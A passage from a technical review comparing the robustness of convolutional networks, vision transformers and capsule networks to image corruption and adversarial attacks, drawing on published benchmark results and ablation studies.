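Zᵢⱼ measures how well a "query" computed from patch i matches a "key" computed from patch j. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. A real layer also multiplies each xⱼ by a learned matrix. A convolution's mixing weights are fixed after training, whereas attention computes new ones for every image.

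Two popular backbones lie between these designs. Swin shifts its local attention windows from one layer to the next so that information spreads between them, and it merges patches into coarser maps as a ResNet does. ConvNeXt keeps fixed, shared filters but enlarges them to 7 by 7. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) describes ConvNeXt as very close to transformers in its training recipe and design choices. According to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), such networks recovered much of the transformers' advantage without attention.

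### Why an architectural property might survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the filter k and the matrices that produce queries and keys, but not the convolution and attention formulas. A 3 by 3 filter still covers nine positions, and attention weights still sum to 1. Any robustness that followed from these facts alone would survive any fine-tuning. Lébé and colleagues' constrained layers offer that kind of guarantee, because their bound holds for all values of the layers' weights.

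No comparable theorem connects ordinary convolution or attention with robustness. The formulas limit which functions a network can compute, and training determines which of those it does compute. For example, an attention layer can reduce the influence of a noisy patch, but only if the learned queries and keys give that patch a low Z. Fine-tuning can change both the queries and the keys, so the layer may stop reweighting patches usefully even though it still can reweight them.

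The argument also needs evidence that the architecture caused the robustness. Such evidence is hard to get because transformers and convolutional networks usually differ in size, pretraining data and training recipe as well as architecture.

### Classifiers with matched training

Early comparisons suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In 2021, Shao and others reported that convolutions can make a model more vulnerable to attack, and Bhojanapalli and others reported that transformers pretrained on enough data withstand corruption better. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies compared a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with a ViT-B (about 86 million), and that the two models were trained differently.

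They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After 100 passes through ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At a budget of 4/255, both scored zero.

The researchers then trained both models adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255. DeiT-S was well ahead until they changed only the ResNet's activation function, from ReLU to the GELU used in transformers. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero, which creates a sharp corner at zero. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and this smoothness makes the gradients more useful for adversarial training.

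| Model | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

A convolutional network can therefore be as robust to attack as a transformer of similar size. But each needed its own training recipe, so the experiment does not show that the two respond alike to the same training. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and DeiT-S reached only 31.9% accuracy under PGD with the ResNet's recipe.

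The transformer still performed better on shifted images. The next table includes the best ResNet recipe that Bai and colleagues found, and two models trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The ImageNet-C column gives error under corruption, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized ImageNet |
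|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |

Better training narrowed the gap in corruption error from 9.9 points to 4.3. Distillation did not close the rest, and a DeiT-S distilled from the weaker ResNet was still more robust than the ResNet. Bai and colleagues concluded that self-attention-like architectures were the main reason for this greater robustness.

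The term "self-attention-like" is broad, however, because DeiT-S also differs from a ResNet in how it divides up the image and arranges its layers. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) examined these other design choices and found several that improve robustness. Its modified ResNets, which contain no attention, matched or outperformed transformers on distribution-shifted images.

Comparing ConvNeXt with Swin also suggests that attention is not necessary for tolerance of corruption. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports a corruption error of 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 62.0 for Swin-T (lower is better), although both have about 28 million weights and were trained on ImageNet alone. For the larger versions, the errors are 46.8 for ConvNeXt-B and 54.4 for Swin-B. The paper seems to scale this error differently from Bai and colleagues, so only comparisons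 within each study are safe. ConvNeXt-T is also 0.9 points more accurate than Swin-T on clean images, which may explain a little of its lead but hardly all of it.

Which design is more robust also depends on what changes in the image. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) varied one factor at a time in simulated scenes. Swin was more robust when part of the object was hidden, while ConvNeXt was more robust to changes in object size and to unusual views from above or the front. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that transformers generally rely on more robust features than convolutional networks, but notes that EfficientNet, a convolutional design, can be about as robust.

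### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

A transformer processes an image patch by patch, so damaging a few patches is a natural test of attention. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as the transformer DeiT-small (DeiT-S). Each image had 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In one experiment, they applied noise, blur and the other standard corruptions to randomly chosen patches at the highest severity. In another, they replaced one to four patches with noise and adjusted the noise over up to 10,000 gradient steps to make the model err, with no limit on how far the pixels could change.

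The fooling rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, so lower is better.

| Patches changed | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer tolerated corrupted patches better than the ResNet did, but a single adversarial patch covering about 0.5% of the image fooled the transformer twice as often.

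The attention formula can explain both results. Suppose a layer has 196 patches and a class token, which collects information for the classifier, and every Z is 0. Each of the 197 inputs then has a weight of about 0.5%. If corruption lowers one patch's Z to −3, its weight falls to about 0.03%, and the layer almost ignores it. If an attacker raises that Z to 10, its weight rises to about 99%, and the other inputs contribute almost nothing to the average. Neither shift in weight can happen in a convolution, because its mixing weights do not depend on the image.

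Attention maps supported this account. DeiT attended less to corrupted patches and more to adversarial ones, while the ResNet's maps hardly changed. The gradients gave weaker support. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. Since it usually lay outside the patch even for DeiT-small, the takeover is often only partial.

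The evidence from altered architectures is more convincing. Mixer-MLP, which also processes patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to the ResNet's. When Gu and colleagues divided every Z by a temperature above 1, which makes the attention weights more even, DeiT became more robust and lost little clean accuracy. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would cut the attacked patch's weight from 99% to 43%.

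Swin was about as robust to adversarial patches as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because Swin computes attention within windows, so one patch can influence only the patches in its own window at each layer. Many detectors and segmenters use Swin, but CLIP's transformer encoders and DINOv2 use global attention and may share DeiT's weakness to adversarial patches. The researchers tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how far a detector or a vision-language model would inherit this weakness.

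The attack also depended on aligning the adversarial patch with the transformer's grid. When the patch could lie anywhere in the image, DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. A finished patch shifted by a single pixel fooled the model only 0.3% of the time. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a car cannot control its position to the pixel, so the figures in the table overstate the threat from printed patches.

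Bai and colleagues had also tested a patch attack, which pastes four textures from a fixed collection onto the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but this gap came from the training images rather than the architecture. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. When ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and one other augmentation, its accuracy under the attack rose to 52.4%.

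### Segmenters and detectors

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested whether these patterns continue downstream in 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmenters and 61 detectors. It scored each model by its lowest mIoU or AP under any single corruption at a given severity, or under any of several attacks.

Models with transformer backbones did clearly better under corruption in both segmentation and detection, though among convolutional detectors, ConvNeXt-B came close. Under adversarial attack, transformers did only slightly better in detection. In segmentation, attacks with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 made nearly every model fail completely, so the two kinds of backbone could not be meaningfully compared at that budget.

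The worst-case score is strict. A few corruptions that simulate motion or fog in three dimensions made every detector fail almost completely, and these determined the score even for models that handled the other corruptions reasonably well. According to the benchmark paper, average scores lead to the same conclusions.

The distinction between convolutional networks and transformers is not always clear. InternImage, the segmenter that generalised best, is classed as a transformer in the benchmark, but its core operation is deformable convolution, a filter whose sampling locations and the weight given to each sample depend on the image. Like attention, this operation mixes information in a way that depends on the content of the image, but it does not compare patches through queries and keys. InternImage's success is therefore better evidence for content-dependent mixing than for transformers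 as such.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) found that transformer-based segmenters were more reliable than older convolutional ones when the appearance of objects changed, but all types did about equally well when the objects' geometry changed. The paper gives global attention, more pretraining data and larger models as possible reasons for the advantage under appearance changes, but does not separate their effects.

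### Detectors that share a backbone

*Robust Onion* tests whether detectors with the same backbone behave alike. It covers six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that the user names in text. The families differ in their necks, text encoders, training data, and how they combine text with images. Even so, detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness in all but 3 of 23 cases.

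The next table shows some of its results on COCO images that the researchers pixelated by shrinking and then enlarging them. The last column is the share of the clean score that remains, which is one minus the relative drop. EVA-02 is a large vision transformer with about 300 million weights.

| Detector | Backbone | AP, clean | AP, pixelated | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
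| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| MM-GDINO-T | Swin-T | 50.6 | 29.3 | 58% |
| MM-GDINO-B | Swin-B | 52.5 | 35.7 | 68% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| MM-GDINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |

The three Swin-L detectors keep between 67% and 71%, although their clean scores differ by more than nine points, which is good evidence that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector. In these rows, replacing a ResNet-50 with a Swin-T of similar size adds only 4 to 6 points, while moving from Swin-T to Swin-L adds 11 to 13. On this corruption, a bigger backbone helped more than replacing convolution with attention.

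The same backbone can also give very different results depending on how it is trained. RegionCLIP, another detector with a ResNet-50, kept 35% of its score before fine-tuning on COCO and 55% afterwards. FIBER-B, which uses a transformer, only went from 62% to 63%. This is consistent with transformers depending less on how fine-tuning changes the weights, but fine-tuning also raised RegionCLIP's clean score by 17 points, compared with 9 for FIBER-B, so the type of backbone may not be the only reason for the difference.

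*Robust Onion* also compared the backbones' features for clean and heavily pixelated images. The two sets formed separate clusters in the early layers but overlapped much more in the later ones. The researchers therefore froze GLIP-T and added small trainable parts, mainly to adjust the backbone's early features and exchange information between its layers. This required training 2.4 million weights, compared with 232 million when training the whole detector, and raised the detector's score on foggy street scenes from 21.4 to 28.2. Training the whole detector on the same driving images raised the foggy-scene score to 26.9 but cut the score on ordinary COCO images from 46.6 to 3.0. With the small added parts, the COCO score fell only to 33.4.

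### Size, data and recipe

None of these downstream comparisons isolates the effect of architecture. Both benchmarks mostly used models that other groups had published, and the larger transformers often had more pretraining data and newer training recipes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that several detectors do well with Swin-L and poorly with ResNet-50, but Swin-L is also about eight times larger.

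The sources disagree about how much model size affects robustness. In *Robust Onion*, a detector's total size correlates with its robustness on COCO at 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the corruption, while the amount of pretraining data correlates at only 0.35 to 0.42. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* finds that size has a moderate effect and design has a larger one.

Depth may matter more for robustness than the number of weights. *Robust Onion* draws this conclusion from Swin-L and EVA-02, which both have 24 blocks and are similarly robust to blur and turbulence, although EVA-02 has about 1.5 times as many weights. The paper lists Swin-B with 12 blocks, like Swin-T, but the standard Swin-B has 24, like Swin-L. The corrected number fits the paper's conclusion better. Among the MM-GDINO detectors in the table, the share kept rises by 10 points from Swin-T to Swin-B, where the depth doubles, and by only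 3 from Swin-B to Swin-L, where it stays the same. But the number of weights also triples from Swin-T to Swin-B, so this comparison doesn't settle which matters more. Depth alone also doesn't explain EVA-02's large lead under pixelation.

Small details of how a model is built and trained can matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention. Gu and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in normalisation method. Their clean accuracy was nearly equal (93.6% and 93.8%), but an adversarial patch fooled one 51.3% of the time and the other 71.1%. Comparing two published backbones that differ in a dozen such details therefore provides little evidence about the effect of any one detail.

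On current evidence, modern convolutional networks and vision transformers both tolerate corruption better than a classic ResNet, and part of that advantage reaches detectors and segmenters. There is no good evidence that the advantage requires attention. Neither architecture offers much protection against deliberate attacks without adversarial training, which the ConvNeXt-T in Li and colleagues' detectors had received.

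### Copying attention without copying features

In 2024, Alexander Li and others found that a new model copying a pretrained transformer's attention patterns recovers most of the accuracy of a fine-tuned model but is less robust on shifted images. This suggests that attention patterns alone do not explain the transformer's robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) investigates why the new model is less robust.

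Ponnock trained three kinds of ViT-S student to classify 100 ImageNet classes. The teacher was a ViT-S pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The first kind of student started from the teacher's weights and underwent ordinary fine-tuning. The second started from random weights and had to learn its own features, but a loss term made the attention in every layer match the teacher's. The third learned from scratch.

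The copied attention was nearly identical to the teacher's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.017, where zero means identical patterns. The divergence for the fine-tuned student was 1.65, even though that student started with the teacher's weights. The next table shows what share of its ordinary accuracy each student kept on four naturally shifted test sets, such as sketches and new photographs, and on synthetic corruptions. The ranges cover different training runs.

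| Student | Kept on natural shifts | Kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the teacher | 49.1–49.6% | 75.5% |
| Copied attention, stopped early | 43.7–47.8% | 64.5–70.5% |
| Copied attention, full training | 48.5–49.0% | 70.7–71.2% |
| From scratch | 41.7–42.0% | 72.2% |

The usual practice of stopping when accuracy levels off had ended training too soon. The attention patterns settled within about 24 passes through the data and accuracy levelled off next, but robustness was still rising near the end of the 300-pass schedule. With full training, the gap on natural shifts nearly closed. Ponnock also made the copied attention vary more from patch to patch, by half the difference between the copying and the fine-tuned students, and detected no change in robustness. With three runs per setting, the test could have missed an effect of a few points.

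Ponnock concludes that the robustness is probably in the features and not in the visible attention pattern. The timing fits this conclusion, but the student trained from scratch complicates it. With the same architecture and nearly the same length of training, that student kept about 7 points less on natural shifts than the fully trained students with copied attention. Copying attention seems to have helped on natural shifts, perhaps by leading to better features. It did not help at all under corruption, although that comparison rests on a single run from scratch.

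These students all have the same architecture, but they kept between 42% and 50% of their accuracy on natural shifts. So a vision transformer's architecture does not fully determine its robustness. The experiment used a small model and a small dataset, and it did not test detection or segmentation.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Large vision transformers can also pass on a defect that barely shows in classification scores. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2's output tokens, the feature vectors it produces for each image patch. In the largest model, about 2.4% of tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

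The high-norm tokens mostly occurred in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on the tokens to find out what they contained. The models could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens also gave worse reconstructions of the patch's pixels. But the models could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a single high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. The researchers infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and loses the patches' local content as a result.

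High-norm patches hardly affect a classifier, because it can use the class token, but a segmenter labels each patch from that patch's own features. DINOv2 would cut the street photograph into about 5,200 patches, and at the same rate about 120 of them would be high-norm. Many of these would probably lie in the sky or on the road and have features that describe the whole scene instead of that region.

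To give the network somewhere else to store this information, Darcet and colleagues added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. In models pretrained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the registers took over their role. Four registers increase the computation by less than 2%. The table shows results with frozen backbones. Object discovery is the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which a method that uses no labels locates an object.

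| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 37.1 |

How much registers help depends on how the downstream method uses the features. Object discovery, which compares patches directly, gained 20 points with DINOv2. Segmentation with a trained linear head gained 1.3 points, presumably because the head can learn to compensate for some of the high-norm tokens. Object discovery with OpenCLIP gained nothing. For that model, the method uses a different set of internal features, in which high-norm tokens did not appear even without registers.

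Later work confirmed that the remedy works, but not all of the original explanation. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found high-norm tokens in several small models too, so size alone does not cause them. In a small Swin, these tokens preserved the pixels of their patch slightly better than ordinary tokens did, the reverse of what happens in DINOv2. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) found that defective tokens can also have unusually low norms, and describes their cause as unclear. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) examines what register and high-norm tokens do in DINOv2, a question that remains open. The original DINO has the same basic architecture but no high-norm tokens, so something in the training produces them.

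Developers who use a published backbone usually cannot repeat its pretraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a repair that does not require them to. It traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons. The repair redirects those neurons' output to an extra token that the developer adds when running the model. Results in classification, segmentation and depth estimation were comparable to those of models pretrained with registers. In vision-language models, the same change made the text output correspond better to the relevant parts of the image.

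## Capsule networks: the promise of built-in robustness

Capsule networks were designed to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, above all their trouble with viewpoints missing from the training images. If the design worked, the robustness would come from the architecture, and a capsule backbone might keep it through fine-tuning.

### How a capsule layer works

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the version that most later studies test. Each capsule outputs a vector, instead of the single number a convolutional network uses to signal a pattern. The vector's length, which is always below 1, indicates whether the pattern is present. Its direction encodes the pattern's pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. If a wheel in the image turns slightly, the wheel capsule's vector should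 change direction but keep its length.

Let uᵢ be the output of capsule i in one layer, and let j be a capsule in the next layer, which represents a larger whole. The network computes j's output, vⱼ, as follows.

1. Each lower capsule casts a vote for the pose of each possible whole: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ. The matrix Wᵢⱼ, learned in training, encodes how the part sits within the whole.
2. Coupling coefficients divide each lower capsule's influence among the wholes: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The b values usually start at zero, so the first division is equal.
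3. Each higher capsule adds up its weighted votes: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ.
4. Squashing brings the length of the sum below 1 without changing its direction: vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) × sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖.
5. Votes that agree with the result gain influence: bᵢⱼ increases by vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ. The procedure then returns to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds. Training fixes the matrices, but this "dynamic routing" computes new coupling coefficients for every image.

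In an invented example, a wheel capsule and a door capsule vote on the poses of two possible wholes, a car and a house. Both vote (2, 0) for the car, but for the house the wheel votes (0, 2) and the door votes (0, −2). Every coupling starts at 0.5. The weighted sum of the votes for the car is (2, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.8, 0), while the votes for the house cancel to zero. Each part's agreement is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with the car and 0 with the house, so its coupling to the car rises to e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1), or 0.83, in the next round.

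| Round | Coupling of each part to the car | Length of the car's sum | Length of the car's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3.88 | 0.94 |

The house capsule stays at zero throughout.

The original network for MNIST digits has only one such routing layer. Two ordinary convolutional layers produce 1,152 "primary" capsules of 8 values each, and the routing layer combines their predictions into ten digit capsules of 16 values each. During training, a small decoder also reconstructs the image from the correct digit's capsule, which pushes that capsule to encode how the digit looks.

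### Reasons to expect robustness, and the early results

When a camera moves, the poses of a wheel and a car change together, but the relation between them stays the same. A matrix that encodes this relation should therefore work from viewpoints that the network has never seen. Convolution generalizes this way only to shifts across the image. Routing should also help with overlapping objects, because a stroke already assigned to one digit contributes little to another.

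The case for resistance to attack was weaker. Researchers hoped that a design closer to human vision would be harder to fool, and an attacker might have to make many votes agree on the same wrong object. The decoder offered another defence, since the system can flag an input as suspicious if the redrawn image looks unlike it.

Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits placed at random positions, then tested both on affNIST, in which the digits are also slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled. Both scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits. On the transformed ones, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. On pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average, the capsule network had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the convolutional network.

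The pairs always contained two different digits, because a capsule can represent only one instance of its type at each location. Two overlapping pedestrians would break that assumption. Capsule networks also did poorly on CIFAR-10, where seven of them together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blame the varied backgrounds, since capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image.

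Later capsule networks did well on smallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs. Zhao and Cheng (2021), in *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing*, compared models that all scored 96.3% on photographs taken from familiar camera directions. On photographs from new directions, three capsule networks scored between 86.3% and 86.9%, while a convolutional network with more than ten times as many weights scored 80.0%.

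### Taking the capsule network apart

The results of these comparisons depend on which convolutional network is the baseline. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, found that Sabour and colleagues used a weak one. It had smaller filters than the capsule network and no global average pooling, the step in which a ResNet averages its last grid of features.

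They identified five components that distinguish the capsule network: the transformation matrices, dynamic routing, squashing, the decoder, and a margin loss, which pushes the correct capsule's length above 0.9 and the others' below 0.1. They then removed or replaced one component at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy from each component, in percentage points.

| Component | Transformed digits (affNIST) | Overlapping digits |
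|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing, instead of equal weights | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Separate matrices for each primary capsule, instead of shared ones | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Squashing | +13.1 | +6.0 |
| Decoder | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| Margin loss, instead of cross-entropy | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The first column starts from a simplified capsule network that already has shared matrices and no routing, while the second starts from the full design. Accuracy on affNIST varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the effects of the decoder and the margin loss on that accuracy are too small to interpret.

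Routing and separate matrices reduced robustness to viewpoint, although both were meant to provide it. With separate matrices, the network must learn the same part–whole relation again at each position. With shared matrices and equal weights, the layer in effect averages the same measurement over the whole image, much as global average pooling does.

Gu, Tresp and Hu therefore built a plain network from the capsule network's two convolutional layers, global average pooling and a linear classifier. It scored 94.1% on affNIST with 5.3 million weights, compared with 79% for the original capsule network with 13.5 million.

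That plain network does much worse than the capsule network on overlapping digits, because averaging over positions discards where each stroke is. A different convolutional network, with large filters and fully connected layers instead of pooling, scored 97.1% on these digits, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network.

The remaining test measured whether a change such as rotation affects only a few elements of a capsule's vector, which would make the vector easier to interpret. The score is zero if every element changes equally, and it rises as the change is concentrated in fewer elements. For rotation, the full capsule network scored 0.0031 and a version without routing scored 0.0325. Gu, Tresp and Hu call the version without routing an improved convolutional network, although they acknowledge the equivalence, so whether its higher score favors convolutional networks over capsule networks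 depends partly on which label is used.

A different network did best on each test, and the researchers acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on all three. The study is still strong evidence against dynamic routing as a source of robustness to viewpoint, though the researchers tested this robustness only on small images of digits. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) had already compared five routing algorithms against equal and random weights. Its networks still worked when the researchers trained them with one kind of routing and tested them with another.

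### The Vote Attack

Capsule networks had seemed more robust than convolutional ones under standard attacks. One such attack, PGD, has to compute its gradient back through several rounds of routing. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) conjectured that the attacks were failing because this makes the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples.

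Their Vote Attack bypasses the routing. It averages the votes for each class with equal weights, squashes the average and uses its length as the class's score. PGD then searches for a perturbation that damages these scores, and the complete network, including the routing, classifies the perturbed image.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 and a capsule network that used a ResNet-18 to produce its primary capsules. The adversarial perturbation budget was about 8/255.

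| Model | Training | Clean | PGD on the final output | Vote Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.2 | 0 | n/a |
| Capsule network | Ordinary | 92.8 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.5 | 43.9 | n/a |
| Capsule network | Adversarial | 75.0 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Capsule network | Adversarial, with both attacks | 76.4 | 49.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the ordinary capsule network's apparent robustness disappeared. After adversarial training, the capsule networks and the ResNet were almost equally robust. On house-number digits, the adversarially trained ResNet kept 36.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 34.9% for the better of the two capsule networks.

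The defence based on redrawing the image also failed. Gu, Wu and Tresp combined the Vote Attack with a step that makes the redrawn image resemble the input. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacked image both fooled the capsule network and escaped detection in 86% of cases.

The ordinary capsule network's remaining 4.8% does not prove an advantage. The researchers decline to call it more robust because it has more weights than the ResNet and a better attack might lower the figure further.

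### A more favourable study

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *RobCaps*. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper design that uses capsules in most of its layers, with ResNet-20, a small residual network. The table gives accuracy in percent. The PGD budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3/255.

| Dataset | Test | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
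|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shifted, rotated, rescaled | 87.6 | 96.4 |
| Traffic signs | Shifted, rotated, rescaled | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifted, rotated, rescaled | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| MNIST | PGD, 0.05 | 1.2 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | PGD, 0.02 | 50.4 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.005 | 37.5 | 1.4 |

DeepCaps does better in both tests on CIFAR-10, the most complex of the three datasets, and Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules help when images are complex. They also built a convolutional network as deep as DeepCaps but without capsules. It was less robust than DeepCaps to PGD on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and to transformations on all three datasets. This comparison is fairer than the one with ResNet-20, but the two networks also differ in normalisation and loss, and only DeepCaps has a decoder, so the difference in robustness cannot be attributed to the capsules alone.

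The choice of attacks explains much of the difference from the Vote Attack study. Marchisio and colleagues computed the gradient through the complete network rather than attacking the votes directly. On CIFAR-10, they also limited changes to about a sixth of the size that reduced Gu, Wu and Tresp's capsule network to 4.8% accuracy. Their other method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Even with only five steps on CIFAR-10, it fooled every network on every image, although DeepCaps required larger changes (0.34 on average, against 0.12 for ResNet-20).

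However, hidden gradients in the routing cannot be the whole explanation. When Marchisio and colleagues cut the routing to a single round, which leaves the weights equal, the Carlini–Wagner attack became less effective, fooling the network on 74% of MNIST images instead of 87%. If routing protected DeepCaps by obscuring the gradient, removing it should have made the attack more effective. But the attack ran for so few steps that it may have stopped before it could fool the network on more images.

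The studies agree more than their titles suggest. In *RobCaps*, too, routing hardly affected accuracy on transformed images, and DeepCaps did slightly better without routing on all three datasets. DeepCaps also reuses weights across capsules in one layer, which resembles the sharing that helped in Gu, Tresp and Hu's ablation. Whether capsules without routing are more robust than a good convolutional network is still in dispute. *RobCaps* does not settle this, because it includes no attack designed for capsules and no adversarially trained convolutional network.

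### Capsules on ImageNet

Most backbones learn from a large dataset before reuse, and capsule networks have struggled at that stage. Zhao and Cheng report 63.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.1% for STAR-Caps, a 2019 design. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. That comparison puts capsule networks at a disadvantage, since Zhao and Cheng adapted a network with only about 2.9 million weights, roughly a ninth as many as ResNet-50. But their network begins with a convolutional layer and a residual block, so it isn't a pure capsule network.

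It replaces repeated routing with a single calculation. Several matrices produce votes from the same neighbourhood of capsules, and each cluster's average vote is weighted in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its votes. For example, two clusters with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

When Zhao and Cheng fixed all the weights as equal, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.9% to 33.0%. This rise may come from losing nonlinearity rather than from ignoring agreement between votes, because their capsule layers have no ReLU or similar activation function and the routing supplies most of the nonlinearity that a deep network needs. The result may therefore not contradict the evidence that routing is useless.

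In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) examined 121 capsule network architectures with up to several routing layers. In theory, the couplings between capsules should form a different tree of parts and wholes for each image. They found little sign of this in a network trained on digits with 16 capsules in each intermediate layer. In two of its four routing layers, a capsule had, in effect, fewer than two possible targets, so its route was nearly the same for every image. The primary capsules were active for every image, although a capsule should be inactive when its part is absent.

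Many capsules higher up had stopped working altogether. On average, 56% of those in the third layer and 63% of those in the fourth were "dead", with outputs near zero for every image. The gradient explains why they do not recover:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = ∂L/∂ûᵢⱼ · uᵢ

A capsule's matrices change in proportion to its output uᵢ. The gradient that reaches uᵢ is proportional to the matrices, so once both are small, neither grows back. Deeper networks had more dead capsules, which limits how much they gain from depth. Networks that used equal weights instead of routing were more accurate, presumably because all their capsules stayed in use.

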